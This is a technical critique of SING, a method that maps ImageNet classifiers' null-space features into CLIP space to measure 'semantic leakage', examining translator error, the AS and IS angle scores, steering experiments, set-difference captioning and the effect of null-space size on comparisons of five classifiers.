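A CLIP-based translator can describe the null component because its target contains information about the photograph that the head may not use. For the same reason, its descriptions may reflect CLIP more than the classifier. Sammani and colleagues say their method preserves the classifier's "reasoning process", but matching probabilities can't show this, because two networks can compute the same probabilities from different features.

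Methods that don't use CLIP can also import unrelated meanings from a text encoder. For the bird called a drake, TextUnlock found concepts such as "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name with the musician Drake. For the African grey parrot, it found "Ethiopian" and "Tanzania". Sammani and colleagues report that such mistakes contribute only about 0.01 percent of the prediction score, but a list of words could easily mislead a reader.

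### How close the translations come

Yadid and colleagues compared their linear translator with three non-linear ones on 2,000 photographs from 16 classes. The angles in the table are calculated from the mean cosines.

| Translator | Mean cosine with the real CLIP vector | Angle | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 0.9049 | 25.2° | 0.0822 |
| Residual network | 0.9045 | 25.2° | 0.0824 |
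| Four-layer network | 0.9023 | 25.5° | 0.0843 |
| Linear map | 0.8946 | 26.5° | 0.0914 |

The best non-linear network reduced the squared error by 10 percent and the angle by just over a degree. A linear map therefore loses little accuracy on natural feature vectors, and it can translate the null component separately, so using one seems reasonable.

The angle of 26 degrees is well above the roughly 10 degrees at which changes became visible in SING's example pictures, although a cosine of 0.89 sounds better.

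The cosine also needs a baseline, because CLIP's image vectors all point in broadly similar directions. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine with their mean direction is the square root of the average cosine between pairs. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between two images, so a translator that ignored its input and always returned the mean image vector would score 0.69. A translator that returned the mean vector of the correct class would score higher. If two photographs of the same class had an average cosine of 0.80, it would score 0.89, the same as SING's linear map. The average may be different for the 16 classes, but without such a baseline the figure doesn't measure how much the translation conveys beyond the class.

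As a further check, Yadid and colleagues repeated their comparison of five classifiers with EVA02, another vision-language model, in place of CLIP. They compared the classifiers by the ratio of two angles, the overall change in the translation (IS) and the change relative to the class phrase (AS). The order of the classifiers was the same, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on a quirk of CLIP alone. It could still depend on the fitting procedure, because both comparisons used the same classifiers and null components, and a bias in how the fit treats null components could affect both rankings in the same way.

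For the second check, Yadid and colleagues trained new classification heads on 500,000 feature vectors, before and after translation. Across models, the two sets of accuracies had a correlation of 0.972, so models with more accurate heads before translation tended to have more accurate heads afterwards. This doesn't show that translation preserved accuracy, because the correlation would be exactly 1 even if translation had halved every model's accuracy.

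The larger problem is that this test used only the row-space part of the feature vectors, so it supports the translator only for the part the head responds to. SING's main measurements concern the null-space part, which the head ignores. A similar test on null components would be easy to run.

### Errors that cancel

Differences smaller than the 26-degree translation error can still be meaningful, because SING applies the same matrix to two vectors with the same row-space part. Much of the error is therefore shared, and shared error has less effect on the angle between the two translations. If the errors were unrelated, a true angle of 5 degrees could come out as anything from 0 to 58 degrees.

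To see what cancels, suppose that an ideal linear translator A* exists and that the fitted one is A = A* + E, where E is the error. Then

T(f) − T(f̃) = A* Π_n f + E Π_n f

SING's comparison cancels the error in translating the row-space part, E Π_p f. It is also unaffected by anything in the real CLIP vector that no linear map could predict from f, because neither translation contains it. The tests on row-space features could have detected both of these errors, but not the error in translating the null component, which remains in full.

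The cancellation is also less complete for angles than for differences. Errors in the row-space part can change the length and direction of T(f), and the same shift turns a short vector more than a long one. A shift of 0.2 at right angles to T(f) turns it by 11 degrees if its length is 1 and by 22 degrees if its length is 0.5.

There is no real CLIP vector to compare T(f̃) with, since f̃ may not belong to any image. One could still estimate the remaining error from pairs of real photographs whose feature vectors differ mainly in the null space. If the angles between their translations matched the angles between their real CLIP vectors, the match would directly support SING's measurements.

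### How weight decay can give the null component a meaning

The error E Π_n f need not be random. Weight decay can make the translator rely on a null component that adds no information. For example, suppose p is a number from the row space and n is a number from the null space, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 across photographs. The translator has to predict a CLIP coordinate that equals p.

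Without weight decay, the best weights are 1 for p and 0 for n. Null removal then leaves the translation unchanged, as it should. With a penalty of 0.1 added to the diagonal of the correlation matrix, the weights have to satisfy

1.1 w_p + 0.9 w_n = 1
0.9 w_p + 1.1 w_n = 0.9

The solution is w_p = 0.725 and w_n = 0.225. Since n is nearly a copy of p, sharing the weight between them reduces the sum of squared weights with little loss of accuracy. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.015, but the sum of squared weights falls from 1 to 0.576, so the total loss drops from 0.100 to 0.073.

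A photograph with p = 1 and n = 0.9, the value of n expected given p, has a translation of 0.93. Null removal sets n to zero, which lowers the translation to 0.725. If this coordinate stood for "jellyfish", the photograph would seem to have lost more than a fifth of its jellyfish content, although p still contains all of it.

In this example, the null space contains information about jellyfish, because one could predict the coordinate fairly well from n alone. But the head loses nothing by ignoring n, because p carries the same information. If removing the null component changes the translation, that component may hold meaning that the row space lacks, or it may hold a redundant copy of what is in the row space. Only the first case would suggest that the classifier overlooks something useful.

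How much this affects SING depends on the penalty. Yadid and colleagues give a weight decay of 0.1 for their non-linear translators but no value for the linear one, which they fitted with the scikit-learn library. Scikit-learn applies the penalty to the summed error rather than the average, so with 10,000 photographs, a setting of 1 would equal a penalty of only 0.0001 in the illustration, and the weight on n would be a negligible 0.0005. But if p and n each had a variance of 0.001 instead of 1, the same setting would again give weights of 0.725 and 0.225. The effect is therefore strongest for directions in which the features vary little.

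One could test for this problem directly by fitting one translator to the row-space part of the feature vectors and another to the whole vectors, choosing the best penalty for each, and comparing their errors on new photographs. If the whole vectors gave no better predictions, the null component would add nothing that a linear map into CLIP can use, and any meaning SING assigned to it would be redundant or spurious. In the illustration, the translator that uses only p would need no penalty and make no errors. Yadid and colleagues do not report this comparison.

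### CLIP's blind spots

Even a perfect translator could describe only what CLIP represents. *From What to How* (2025) identifies internal components of CLIP that contribute to confident but wrong matches with ImageNet classes, and collects images that activate them. On these images, matching images to phrases with CLIP was less affected by misleading correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. It did significantly worse when a phrase had several meanings or the picture contained writing. Larger versions of CLIP did better.

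Moayeri and colleagues add that CLIP's text encoder often fails to capture negation and weights the words of a longer phrase unevenly. When they searched for photographs of a dog on the beach at sunset, they required each image to have a high cosine similarity with "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset" separately. To exclude something, they required a low cosine similarity with its name. The same approach would suit descriptions of null components, because the encoder is unlikely to represent a phrase such as "a jellyfish without tentacles" correctly.

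If CLIP's image encoder barely captures a property, such as the number of objects, a null component that holds this property will hardly change the translated features, so SING will understate how much the classifier ignores. Colour may be another such property, since most of Moayeri and colleagues' networks recognised it better than CLIP did. If the image encoder captures the property but the text encoder misrepresents the phrase for it, SING will get the overall angle right but name the property wrongly. Replacing CLIP with another vision-language model can expose some of these errors, but not those that both models share.

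### What joining two networks can prove

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that different vision models store information in similar ways. Earlier work that they review suggests the same. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with a trained linear layer, and later studies used such joins to compare what networks have learned.

A working join is limited evidence that two networks encode the same properties. Suppose one classifier recognises school buses by their yellow paint and another by their shape. The two cues nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so least squares will map the first network's "yellow" to the second network's "bus-shaped", and the second head will keep almost all its accuracy. Images of white school buses would reveal the mistake, but a test set of ordinary photographs contains few of them.

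Moayeri and colleagues chose affine maps because a more flexible map might change the meaning of the features. An affine map can still do this here, since a single weight is enough to translate a feature for yellow as one for bus shape. In SING, the same mistake would make the translation of a null component that holds only paint colour suggest the whole object. Removing that component would then seem to make the picture less like a school bus, when the head had only ignored its colour.

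The zero-shot results count against the most extreme version of this worry, that the translator conveys only ImageNet classes. Such a translator would probably do poorly on colours and textures, where the translated networks did well. Many of them also stayed accurate on images unlike their training data, where familiar combinations of cues are less reliable. So the translations convey more than class labels, at least for whole feature vectors. Photographs that separate cues, such as buses repainted in several colours, would settle the question for null components by showing whether the translated component depends on the colour or the vehicle.

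## Putting the difference into words

Translation maps a feature vector and its equivalent to two points, T(f) and T(f̃), in the image region of CLIP's space. SING describes the change from one to the other with two angles, only one of which involves a phrase.

### Attribute Score and Image Score

Let t be CLIP's text vector for a phrase, and write ∠(x, y) for the angle between two vectors. The Attribute Score is

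AS = ∠(T(f), t) − ∠(T(f̃), t)

and the Image Score is

IS = ∠(T(f), T(f̃))

AS is positive when null removal moves the feature towards the phrase and negative when it moves the feature away. IS is never negative and does not depend on a phrase. Yadid and colleagues mostly use the phrase "an image of a" followed by the true class. For that phrase they want AS close to zero, because the changes a classifier ignores should not affect the class. They want IS to be large, because a classifier should tolerate many backgrounds, poses and colours.

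The sign of AS is easy to misread because null removal takes the null component away. A negative AS means that component was bringing the translation closer to the phrase. The online demo of the method, *SING* (2026), describes a negative AS as the null space "reinforcing" the concept and a positive one as "suppressing" it. These terms apply only to the translation, because the head doesn't respond to the null component, so it can't suppress a concept in the classifier's scores.

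Suppose CLIP vectors had only three numbers. Let T(f) = (3, 9, 0), and let T map the null component to (1, 0, 2), so that T(f̃) = (2, 9, −2). The phrase "jellyfish" has the vector (1, 0, 0), and "umbrella" has the vector (0, 1, −3).

| Phrase | Angle before null removal | Angle after | AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jellyfish" | 71.6° | 77.8° | −6.2° |
| "umbrella" | 72.5° | 59.8° | +12.7° |

IS is 13.6 degrees in both rows because it depends only on the two translations. Another phrase could have an AS of exactly zero, because a vector can move while staying the same distance from a phrase.

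### Why AS cannot exceed IS

The angle between two vectors is the length of the shortest path between their directions on a sphere. A detour through a third point can't be shorter, so angles obey the triangle inequality:

∠(T(f), t) ≤ ∠(T(f), T(f̃)) + ∠(T(f̃), t)

Subtracting the last term from both sides gives AS ≤ IS. Exchanging f and f̃ gives −AS ≤ IS, so |AS| ≤ IS for every phrase. In the example, "umbrella" comes close to this limit because null removal turned the translation almost directly towards that phrase.

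SING ranks models by the ratio IS/AS, and higher is supposed to be better. With the absolute value of AS, the ratio for a single image can never fall below 1. For small changes there is a useful approximation:

AS ≈ IS × cos φ

Here φ is the angle between the direction the translation moves and the direction to the phrase. The ratio is therefore about 1/|cos φ|, which depends on the direction of the movement but not its size. A model with an IS of 1 degree and an AS of 0.1 has the same ratio as a model with an IS of 30 degrees and an AS of 3, although the first has almost nothing in its null space that CLIP can detect.

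Meaningless changes also produce high ratios. In a space of 512 numbers, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given phrase, and the average of |cos φ| is about 0.035. Random shifts of the translation would give a ratio of about 28. CLIP's image vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the real ratio for random shifts is probably lower. With 20 directions, it would be about 5.5. A high ratio could mean that the null space holds backgrounds and poses, as Yadid and colleagues hope, or that the translator turns the null component into noise. Measuring the ratio for random null vectors would help distinguish these two cases.

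Averaging signed values can also distort the ratio. If half the images of a class have an AS of 5 degrees and the other half have −5, the average is zero and the ratio is infinite. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this.

### How large a difference is three degrees?

Yadid and colleagues illustrate the scale with one image and five altered versions of it.

| Version | AS | IS |
|---|---|---|
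| Original | 0.00° | 0.0° |
| 1 | 1.58° | 4.0° |
| 2 | 3.80° | 10.8° |
| 3 | 4.70° | 23.0° |
| 4 | 9.48° | 29.0° |
| 5 | 11.29° | 36.2° |

They conclude that changes are barely perceptible below roughly 3 degrees of AS and 10 degrees of IS, and that larger angles produce clear differences, such as a new shape or pose. The *SING* demo uses slightly higher thresholds, reporting "substantial semantic leakage" when |AS| exceeds 4 degrees or IS exceeds 12.

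One image is very little evidence for a scale. Both scores rise together through the series, so we can't tell from it which score tracks the visible change. The pictures also come from Karlo, whose decoder may smooth over some differences and exaggerate others. To measure these thresholds, people could rate many such pairs, for several classes and both kinds of angle.

Ordinary image-caption pairs provide a second reference point for AS. *Modest-Align* (2025) gives the average CLIP similarity of matching MS-COCO pairs as 30.48 (the cosine times 100), which corresponds to 72 degrees. *CLIPScore* reports no negative cosines in four collections of images and texts, and *Faster Diffusion* quotes *CLIPScore*'s observation that values generally run from about 0 to about 0.4, or from 90 degrees down to 66. Even a caption at 90 degrees is only about 18 degrees further from its image than a typical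 matching caption, and the demo's threshold of 4 degrees is more than a fifth of that difference.

By this standard, 3 degrees is a large change. Near the usual angle for a match, it changes the relative probability of two captions about 150-fold. A change that people can barely see in Karlo's pictures could easily determine which caption CLIP ranks higher.

That only happens if the angles to the other captions stay the same, however, and null removal may well shift them all. Let μ be the average feature vector over many photographs. The null component of one photograph splits into a shared part and an individual part:

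Π_n f = Π_n μ + Π_n(f − μ)

Null removal subtracts both the average null component, which all photographs share, and each photograph's deviation from it. With a linear translator, subtracting the shared part shifts every translation by the same amount. If this shift moves the translations away from the image region, their angles to many unrelated phrases could grow together. Computing AS for some irrelevant phrases as well would reveal this. Another option is to subtract only the deviation, Π_n(f − μ), which also leaves the logits unchanged and leaves every photograph with the average null component instead of none.

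IS is harder to calibrate. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's training loss uses only similarities between images and texts. If two texts express the same idea, the loss pulls both to the same distance from a matching image but does not directly constrain the distance between them. By the same argument, two images can fit a caption equally well and still lie far apart. An IS of 12 degrees is small compared with the 62 degrees that Liang and colleagues measured between two average images, but part of it may not correspond to any difference in meaning.

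### Steering towards a phrase

Null removal makes one fixed change to each feature vector. SING can also search the null space for a change that moves the translation towards a chosen phrase. It starts from the cosine similarity s between the translation T(f) and the phrase vector t, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of s with respect to f, which is the direction in feature space that raises the similarity fastest.
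2. Project it onto the null space, d = Π_n g, and divide by its length to get a unit vector d̂.
3. Take a step of chosen length ε, so that f_ε = f + ε d̂.

The logits of f_ε equal those of f for any ε, because d̂ lies in the null space. For a linear translator A, the gradient has a simple form. Write z for A f, and ẑ and t̂ for z and t scaled to length 1. Then

g = Aᵀ(t̂ − s ẑ) / ‖z‖

The bracketed term is the part of the phrase vector perpendicular to the translation, and Aᵀ maps it back into feature space. The projection then removes any component that would change the head's output.

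Suppose the head in the three-number example has a single null direction, with the translation (1, 0, 2). A step of length 1 towards "jellyfish" takes the translation from (3, 9, 0) to (4, 9, 2). The angle to "jellyfish" falls by 5.0 degrees, but the angle to "umbrella" rises by 12.0. The step follows the best available direction, but that direction can affect another phrase more than the intended one, so phrases other than the target are worth checking too.

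If a classifier's null space is large, steering may succeed whatever the classifier has learned. ResNet50's null space has more dimensions than a CLIP vector. If the translator maps that null space onto all of CLIP's dimensions, adding the right null vector can move the translation of any photograph to any chosen point, including the translation of a photograph of something else. DinoViT's smaller null space, which has 24 dimensions if its head has full rank, allows far less. To compare models, Yadid and colleagues choose the step for each one so that IS is 40 degrees. This equalises the change in CLIP's space but not the length of the null vector. Comparing ε with the null components of real photographs would show whether steps of that size occur naturally.

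Edits can also move a vector outside the region of real image vectors. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) examines a simpler edit, adding a text vector directly to an image vector. For example, adding "is not red but blue" to the vector for a picture of a ruby is meant to give a vector close to that of a sapphire picture. The sums drifted away from real image vectors because the text vector also contains components that only texts have. The paper then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, to add only the directions that images and texts share. For CLIP, this improved the score from 0.97 to 0.77, where lower is closer to real images, and retrieval on a fashion dataset did not get worse.

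SING is less exposed to this problem because it adds the translation of a null vector, and its translator was trained only on image vectors. But its target is still a text vector, so the gradient still pushes the translation towards the text region, as far as the translator allows. A simple check would be to measure the distance from the steered translation to its nearest real image vectors, as was done for the ruby edits.

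### What a list of phrases leaves out

Someone has to supply the phrases for both scores, since neither generates a description. SING measures how the angle to each phrase changes. Yadid and colleagues used sets of 30 concepts for two DinoViT classes. If the null component contains something not on the list, such as a watermark, it may show up in the scores for nearby phrases, or barely show up at all even though IS is large.

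A longer list of candidate phrases is more likely to include the right one, but some phrase will always score highest, even for a random null vector. Scoring the phrases against random null vectors of the same length would show how high the top score gets by chance.

Longer phrases have a different problem. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP matches a text to an image largely by which words the text contains, so "a red cup on a blue table" and "a blue cup on a red table" may get much the same AS. The paper also reports that applying a linear map to the text vectors lowers the similarity between images and captions with rearranged words. The text vectors therefore contain some information about how the words are arranged, and applying such a map before computing AS might recover it.

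### Decoding a vector with a language model

Free text requires a model that generates words. *ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) combines CLIP with the language model GPT-2 without training either. GPT-2 starts from a prompt such as "Image of a" and predicts the next word. CLIP encodes the sentence with each of the 512 most likely next words added and compares each version with the image vector. Five gradient steps then adjust GPT-2's stored record of the sentence so far, so that words that fit the image become more probable. A penalty keeps the probabilities close to GPT-2's original ones so that the text stays fluent. This process repeats for every word.

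The image vector can be any vector in CLIP's space, including the difference between the vectors of two images. Subtracting the vector for a picture of one basketball from the vector for a picture of many gave "a bunch", and comparing a red apple with a green one gave "Red". The direction from a skateboard to a skateboarding tournament gave "The event", but the opposite direction gave "schematic fossil view", which has nothing to do with either picture.

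Tewel and colleagues tested 320 relations, such as the one between a dish and its country. They added a difference vector to a new image and checked whether the right answer was among the first five generated words. It was there 28 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the kind of relation. Some mistakes were close, such as Sydney for Canberra, while others were generic, such as "flag" or "flickr image".

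In ordinary captioning, the method can invent details. It captioned a tray of food as "A flight meal being served on the Boeing 707", although a tray can hardly show the type of aircraft. On MS-COCO, its captions had a higher CLIPScore than those of the best trained captioner, 0.87 against 0.78, but this is no evidence of accuracy because the method optimises CLIP similarity directly. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, they scored 14.6 against 140.9. Tewel and colleagues plausibly attribute much of this gap to vocabulary and style, since the trained systems had learned from similar captions.

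Moayeri and colleagues used this decoder to describe each class vector in one word. Judges who saw a collage of images from the class found the word relevant for more than 92 percent of the vectors. A class vector is an easy case, because it stands for one category that usually has a common name.

The same decoder could take A Π_n f, the translation of a null component, as input, but it would produce fluent words for any vector, meaningful or not. It compares only directions, so a null component that turns the translation by half a degree gets the same words as one a hundred times as long in the same direction. The words therefore need to be reported with an IS. One could also decode several random null vectors for comparison, and compute AS for each decoded phrase to see whether null removal moves the translation away from that phrase.

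### Captioning the difference between pictures

Alternatively, a vision-language model could describe how Karlo's pictures for f and f̃ differ, instead of describing the vectors. *MinCU* (2026) traces research on this task from image pairs with crowdsourced descriptions, through synthetic scenes that vary only in factors such as colour, shape and position, to recent general-purpose models.

Such captions are least reliable for small differences. In *Leveraging Textual Compositional Reasoning for Robust Change Captioning* (2025), text from a vision-language model alone tended to be incomplete or misleading when a scene contained several similar objects or the viewpoint changed. The proposed system adds visual evidence from a separate change detector. The captions are also hard to check. For *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), people wrote comparisons for 1,200 image pairs, but they only had to find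 one difference per pair, so a model could describe a real difference that the reference omits.

A single pair of generated pictures also contains accidents of the drawing process. Comparing two sets of images averages many of these out. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, call this task set difference captioning and propose a two-stage method, VisDiff. It captions 20 random images from each set and asks GPT-4 for statements that are truer of set A than of set B. CLIP then scores each statement y against every image in both sets. In its general form, the score is

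s_y = average of v(x, y) over A − average of v(x, y) over B

where v(x, y) measures how well image x fits the statement. VisDiff uses the cosine for v and ranks the statements by how well it separates the two sets (AUROC), discarding those whose difference is not statistically significant. This is close to averaging AS over many images, except that a language model supplies the phrases.

To test the method, Dunlap and colleagues assembled 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. They collected most of the images by searching the web with pairs of sentences that GPT-4 wrote, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains. GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving half marks for partial matches, and its grades correlated at 0.80 with the average grade from four human judges. The table gives the average grade, in percent, of the answer that CLIP ranked first.

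| How the method proposes differences | Style and setting | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the difference between the mean image vectors | 68 | 48 | 13 | 12 |
| Show GPT-4V all 40 images in one grid | 86 | 95 | 75 | 57 |
| Caption the images, then compare the captions | 78 | 88 | 75 | 61 |

The first row shows a problem that may also arise when decoding a null component. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that subtraction works when one set has a property that the other lacks. For example, clip art of an object minus the object leaves "clip art". But "cat" minus "dog" doesn't correspond to anything with a name. Removing a null component is also a subtraction, so the removed part may not be a nameable property either.

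VisDiff seems fairly unlikely to report differences that don't exist. When the researchers mixed the two image sets completely, accuracy fell to nearly zero, as it should, because the significance test rejected the proposed differences. When VisDiff compared images that two ResNets misclassified with images they got right, it proposed "people interacting with objects". As an independent check, the researchers used an object detector to find the images containing people. ResNet50's accuracy was 67.2 percent on those images and 70.0 percent on images without people.

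The method can still miss a good deal, because GPT-4 can't propose a detail that the captions leave out, and the ranker won't rank highly a detail that CLIP can't recognise. The benchmark is also easier than describing a null space in one respect, because every difference in it began as a sentence or a named category, and the contents of a null space did not.

Later work has kept the general approach. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses VisDiff as a baseline, with a prompt for phrases that CLIP can score. It corrects "More realistic images" to "realistic images", for example, so the comparison has to come from the scores. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) writes longer descriptions of whole image sets. It reports strong results on set difference captioning and a user study in which people confirmed that the texts were readable. *Understanding Autonomous Driving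 Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (September 2026) applies the task to driving data and still cites the 187 pairs as a benchmark designed for that task.

Set difference captioning could describe a null direction using only real photographs, without Karlo or a translator. One would compute each photograph's coordinate along the direction, take the hundred highest and the hundred lowest within a class, and run VisDiff on the two sets. The two sets would probably differ in their row-space features as well, because the two parts of a feature vector are often correlated. One would therefore have to match the sets for similar logits before treating any difference as something that doesn't affect the head's output.

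## What the method reports about ImageNet classifiers

Yadid and colleagues used SING to compare five ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that some of these networks leave information about an image's class in the null space, where the head can't use it. They call this semantic leakage. DinoViT did best in all their main comparisons. It also has a much smaller null space than the other four, which could explain part of its lead.

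### Five classifiers compared

All five networks have a head for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they differ in design and training. ResNet50 is the standard network from the earlier examples. ResNext101 is a larger, related network that was first trained on weakly labelled images. BiT is another ResNet, pretrained for use on many tasks. EfficientNet-B4 was trained partly on labels another network produced. DinoViT is a vision transformer that was first trained without labels, with the DINO method.

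For each network, Yadid and colleagues collected 10,000 feature vectors, about ten from each of the 1,000 classes, and fitted a separate translator. They removed the null component from every vector and measured two angles. IS is the overall change in the translation, and AS is the change in its angle to the name of the true class. The translator errors they published come from photographs of only 16 classes, so the translators used for the main results may have larger or smaller errors.

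Null steps left the logits almost unchanged, while random and row-space steps of equal length did not. This check rules out a numerical mistake, but it can't detect leakage, because any correctly computed null space would pass.

The researchers consider a classifier good if it has a wide range of IS values and a narrow range of AS values. They write that class information has leaked if a change within the null space alters the confidence of the classification or even the predicted class. Such a change can't affect either in the classifier itself, because the logits stay the same. In practice, they count a large AS for the class name as leakage, regardless of the classifier's output.

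DinoViT had the highest ratio of IS to AS and ResNext101 the lowest. ResNext101's AS was high and varied widely. Yadid and colleagues consider DinoViT's lead consistent with its pretraining on a large and varied collection beyond ImageNet. Large-scale pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because ResNext101 also had it and came last.

A low ratio does not go with low accuracy either. ResNext101 had a lower ratio than BiT and ResNet50, but it classifies 82.6 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.4 percent for BiT and 76.1 percent for ResNet50. This comparison gives no evidence that class information in ResNext101's null space harms its accuracy.

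After requests during peer review, Yadid and colleagues extended the comparison to more networks. The main text and chart caption give the number of networks as 12, but the supplement's text and table give it as 13. The table also lists EfficientNet-B0 instead of B4, which matters a little because B0 and B4 have null spaces of different sizes.

### Results for single classes

ResNet50's leakage varied by class. Porcupine and Sports Car had a substantially higher AS than most classes, whereas in DinoViT the absolute value of AS was typically below 1 degree. Yadid and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 may rely partly on spurious cues, which appear with a class in the training photographs but aren't part of it, and may therefore leave some real class information unused. A high AS is consistent with this explanation but doesn't identify the cues the head uses instead.

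They found no significant correlation between the two networks' rankings of classes by AS, and conclude that leakage depends on the model and not on the structure of the dataset. However, DinoViT's values may be too small to rank reliably. If its class averages differ by fractions of a degree, and each rests on about ten images, much of the order could be noise, which could hide a real correlation. Ranking the classes twice within each network, using a different half of the images each time, would show how much of the order is stable.

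Yadid and colleagues examined two DinoViT classes, Arabian Camel and Jellyfish, more closely, using 30 phrases and about 1,300 images for each. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 training images and 50 validation images per class, so most of these must be training images, and new photographs might give different angles.

Null removal hardly changed the angles to the phrases for the camel, and "desert" was the closest phrase. Yadid and colleagues argue that a small AS for a loosely related concept can indicate a spurious correlation. They seem to reason that the concept survives null removal and so remains available to the head, which may be using the desert to recognise the camel. The AS values were substantially larger for the jellyfish, which they take to mean that the concepts are closely tied to what the head ignores in jellyfish images.

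The argument about the desert is weak. A small AS isn't specific to "desert", because the camel's other phrases had small values too. AS would also be small if the null components of the camel photographs contained little that the translator could detect. Even if the row space holds information about deserts, the head may give it hardly any weight in the camel's logit. At most, one can infer that desert scenery is common in the camel images and that removing the null component doesn't remove it from the translation.

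### Steering a sports car towards a jellyfish

Yadid and colleagues also compared the networks by steering the features of sports car images within the null space toward "an image of a jellyfish". They chose the step for each network so that IS was 40 degrees, which was also the largest possible AS because AS can't exceed IS.

| Classifier | Absolute AS towards "jellyfish" (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of the maximum |
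|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 12.38° ± 0.52° | 31% |
| ResNet50 | 12.04° ± 0.25° | 30% |
| ResNext101 | 11.15° ± 0.53° | 28% |
| BiT | 9.19° ± 0.31° | 23% |
| DinoViT | 5.0° ± 0.59° | 12.5% |

Yadid and colleagues read the low value for DinoViT as resistance to manipulation, but it is only relatively low. In the demo of the method, *SING*, an AS above 4 degrees counts as substantial leakage after null removal, and DinoViT's 5.0 degrees would exceed that threshold. The experiment also covers only one pair of classes, and the starting class, Sports Car, is one of those in which ResNet50 leaked most. Another starting class might give a smaller gap.

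Karlo's pictures for ResNet50 show features moving towards a camel, a starfish, a pirate, a jellyfish and a jeep while the logits stay fixed. Yadid and colleagues see a security risk, since someone could change a feature's meaning without affecting the classifier's decision. But an attacker who can edit feature vectors could change the logits just as easily, so a hidden change would mainly be useful where another system uses the same features, for example to search for similar pictures. An attacker who can change only pixels would first have to find an image with the steered features, and the experiment doesn't show that one exists.

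### Could the size of the null space explain the ranking?

If both heads have full rank, DinoViT's null space has 24 dimensions and ResNet50's has 1,048. If a null space of d dimensions has a random orientation among m features, it captures on average about √(d/m) of the length of any given vector, including the gradient that points towards a phrase:

DinoViT: √(24/1,024) = 0.15
ResNet50: √(1,048/2,048) = 0.72

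The figures of 15 and 72 percent are calculated from the published architectures, not measured. A trained null space isn't randomly oriented, but the calculation shows what to expect from size alone. DinoViT's null component would be small, and removing it would change the translation little, even if training had done nothing to keep class information out of it. Yadid and colleagues don't control for this effect of size in the paper or the supplement.

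At first sight, the steering experiment avoids the problem, because every network's step produces the same IS. A longer step can make up for a small null space. But it can't make up for having few directions to choose from. As a rough model, suppose the translator treats all n directions of CLIP's space alike and the null space has a random orientation. The cosine of the angle φ between the direction in which the translation moves and the direction to the phrase is then about

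cos φ = √( d / (d + (1 − d/m) n) )

With n = 512, this gives 0.90 for ResNet50 and 0.21 for DinoViT. If the translation starts 80 degrees from the phrase and turns by 40 degrees, it gets about 35 degrees closer for ResNet50 and between 5 and 6 degrees closer for DinoViT. The measured values were 12.04 and 5.0 degrees. The model is too crude to predict individual values, partly because a translator trained on image vectors can't reach every direction in which a text vector lies. But it shows that a difference in size could produce a larger gap than the one observed.

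Size also affects the IS/AS ratio, so a network can get a higher ratio just because its null component is small. For small changes the ratio depends only on the direction of movement, but for larger ones the curvature of the sphere matters. Suppose null removal moves a translation at right angles to the direction of the class phrase, so that the movement is unrelated to the class. If the translation starts 72 degrees from the phrase, a shift of 5 degrees changes that angle by 0.07 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 70. A shift of 20 degrees changes it by 1.1 degrees, which gives a ratio of only about 18.

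Null-space size can't explain some of the results. ResNet50, BiT and ResNext101 all have 2,048 features and null spaces of at least 1,048 dimensions, yet ResNext101 had the lowest ratio, and BiT's AS in the steering experiment was almost 3 degrees lower than ResNet50's. EfficientNet had the highest AS in that experiment, although its null space is smaller than ResNet50's. BiT and ResNet50 are similar in design as well as size, so the difference between them is better evidence for an effect of training than the comparison with DinoViT.

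Camel and jellyfish images pass through the same DinoViT head and the same translator, so the size of the null space can't explain why their AS values differ so much. The jellyfish result suggests that even a 24-dimensional null space can contain something that CLIP recognises. The small null space may therefore not be the only reason DinoViT's AS is typically less than 1 degree.

The counts depend on which singular values one treats as zero. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of language models, describes the strict null space of a learned matrix as brittle and replaces it with an approximate one that includes weak directions. Adding just 100 weak directions to each null space would make DinoViT's five times as large but ResNet50's only a tenth larger. This would make the two networks more comparable, but inputs treated as equivalent would no longer have exactly equal logits.

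### Networks that could serve as controls

The extended comparison already includes networks that could help separate the effects of size and training. The table groups the supplement's 13 networks by the number of features their standard versions pass to the head. For the large vision transformers, *extra timm models*, a file of model definitions on the code-sharing site Hugging Face, confirms a width of 1,024. The null dimensions are calculated on the assumption that the head has full rank.

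| Features | Null dimensions | Share of a random vector's length | Networks, with ImageNet accuracy in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3,096 | 87% | VGG-16 (71.6), VGG-19 (72.4) |
| 2,048 | 1,048 | 72% | ResNet50 (76.1), BiT (80.4), ResNext101 (82.6) |
| 1,536 | 536 | 59% | Swin-L (86.3) |
| 1,280 | 280 | 47% | EfficientNet-B0 (78.7) |
| 1,024 | 24 | 15% | DenseNet-121 (74.4), DinoViT (84.0), ConvNeXt-Base (85.8), DINOv2-L (86.5), DeiT-3-L/16 (87.7), EVA-02-L (89.9) |

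DINOv2-L's place is uncertain because some of its published heads join several vectors of 1,024 numbers, which would give it a much larger null space.

DenseNet-121 would be the most useful control. It has the same number of features as DinoViT, but it is a convolutional network and slightly less accurate than ResNet50. If its AS after null removal were as low as DinoViT's, the most likely reason would be the size of the null space. If its AS were closer to ResNet50's, DinoViT's advantage would probably come from its training or design. The published chart gives only the ratio for each network, but this test requires separate AS and IS values because a small null space should lower both.

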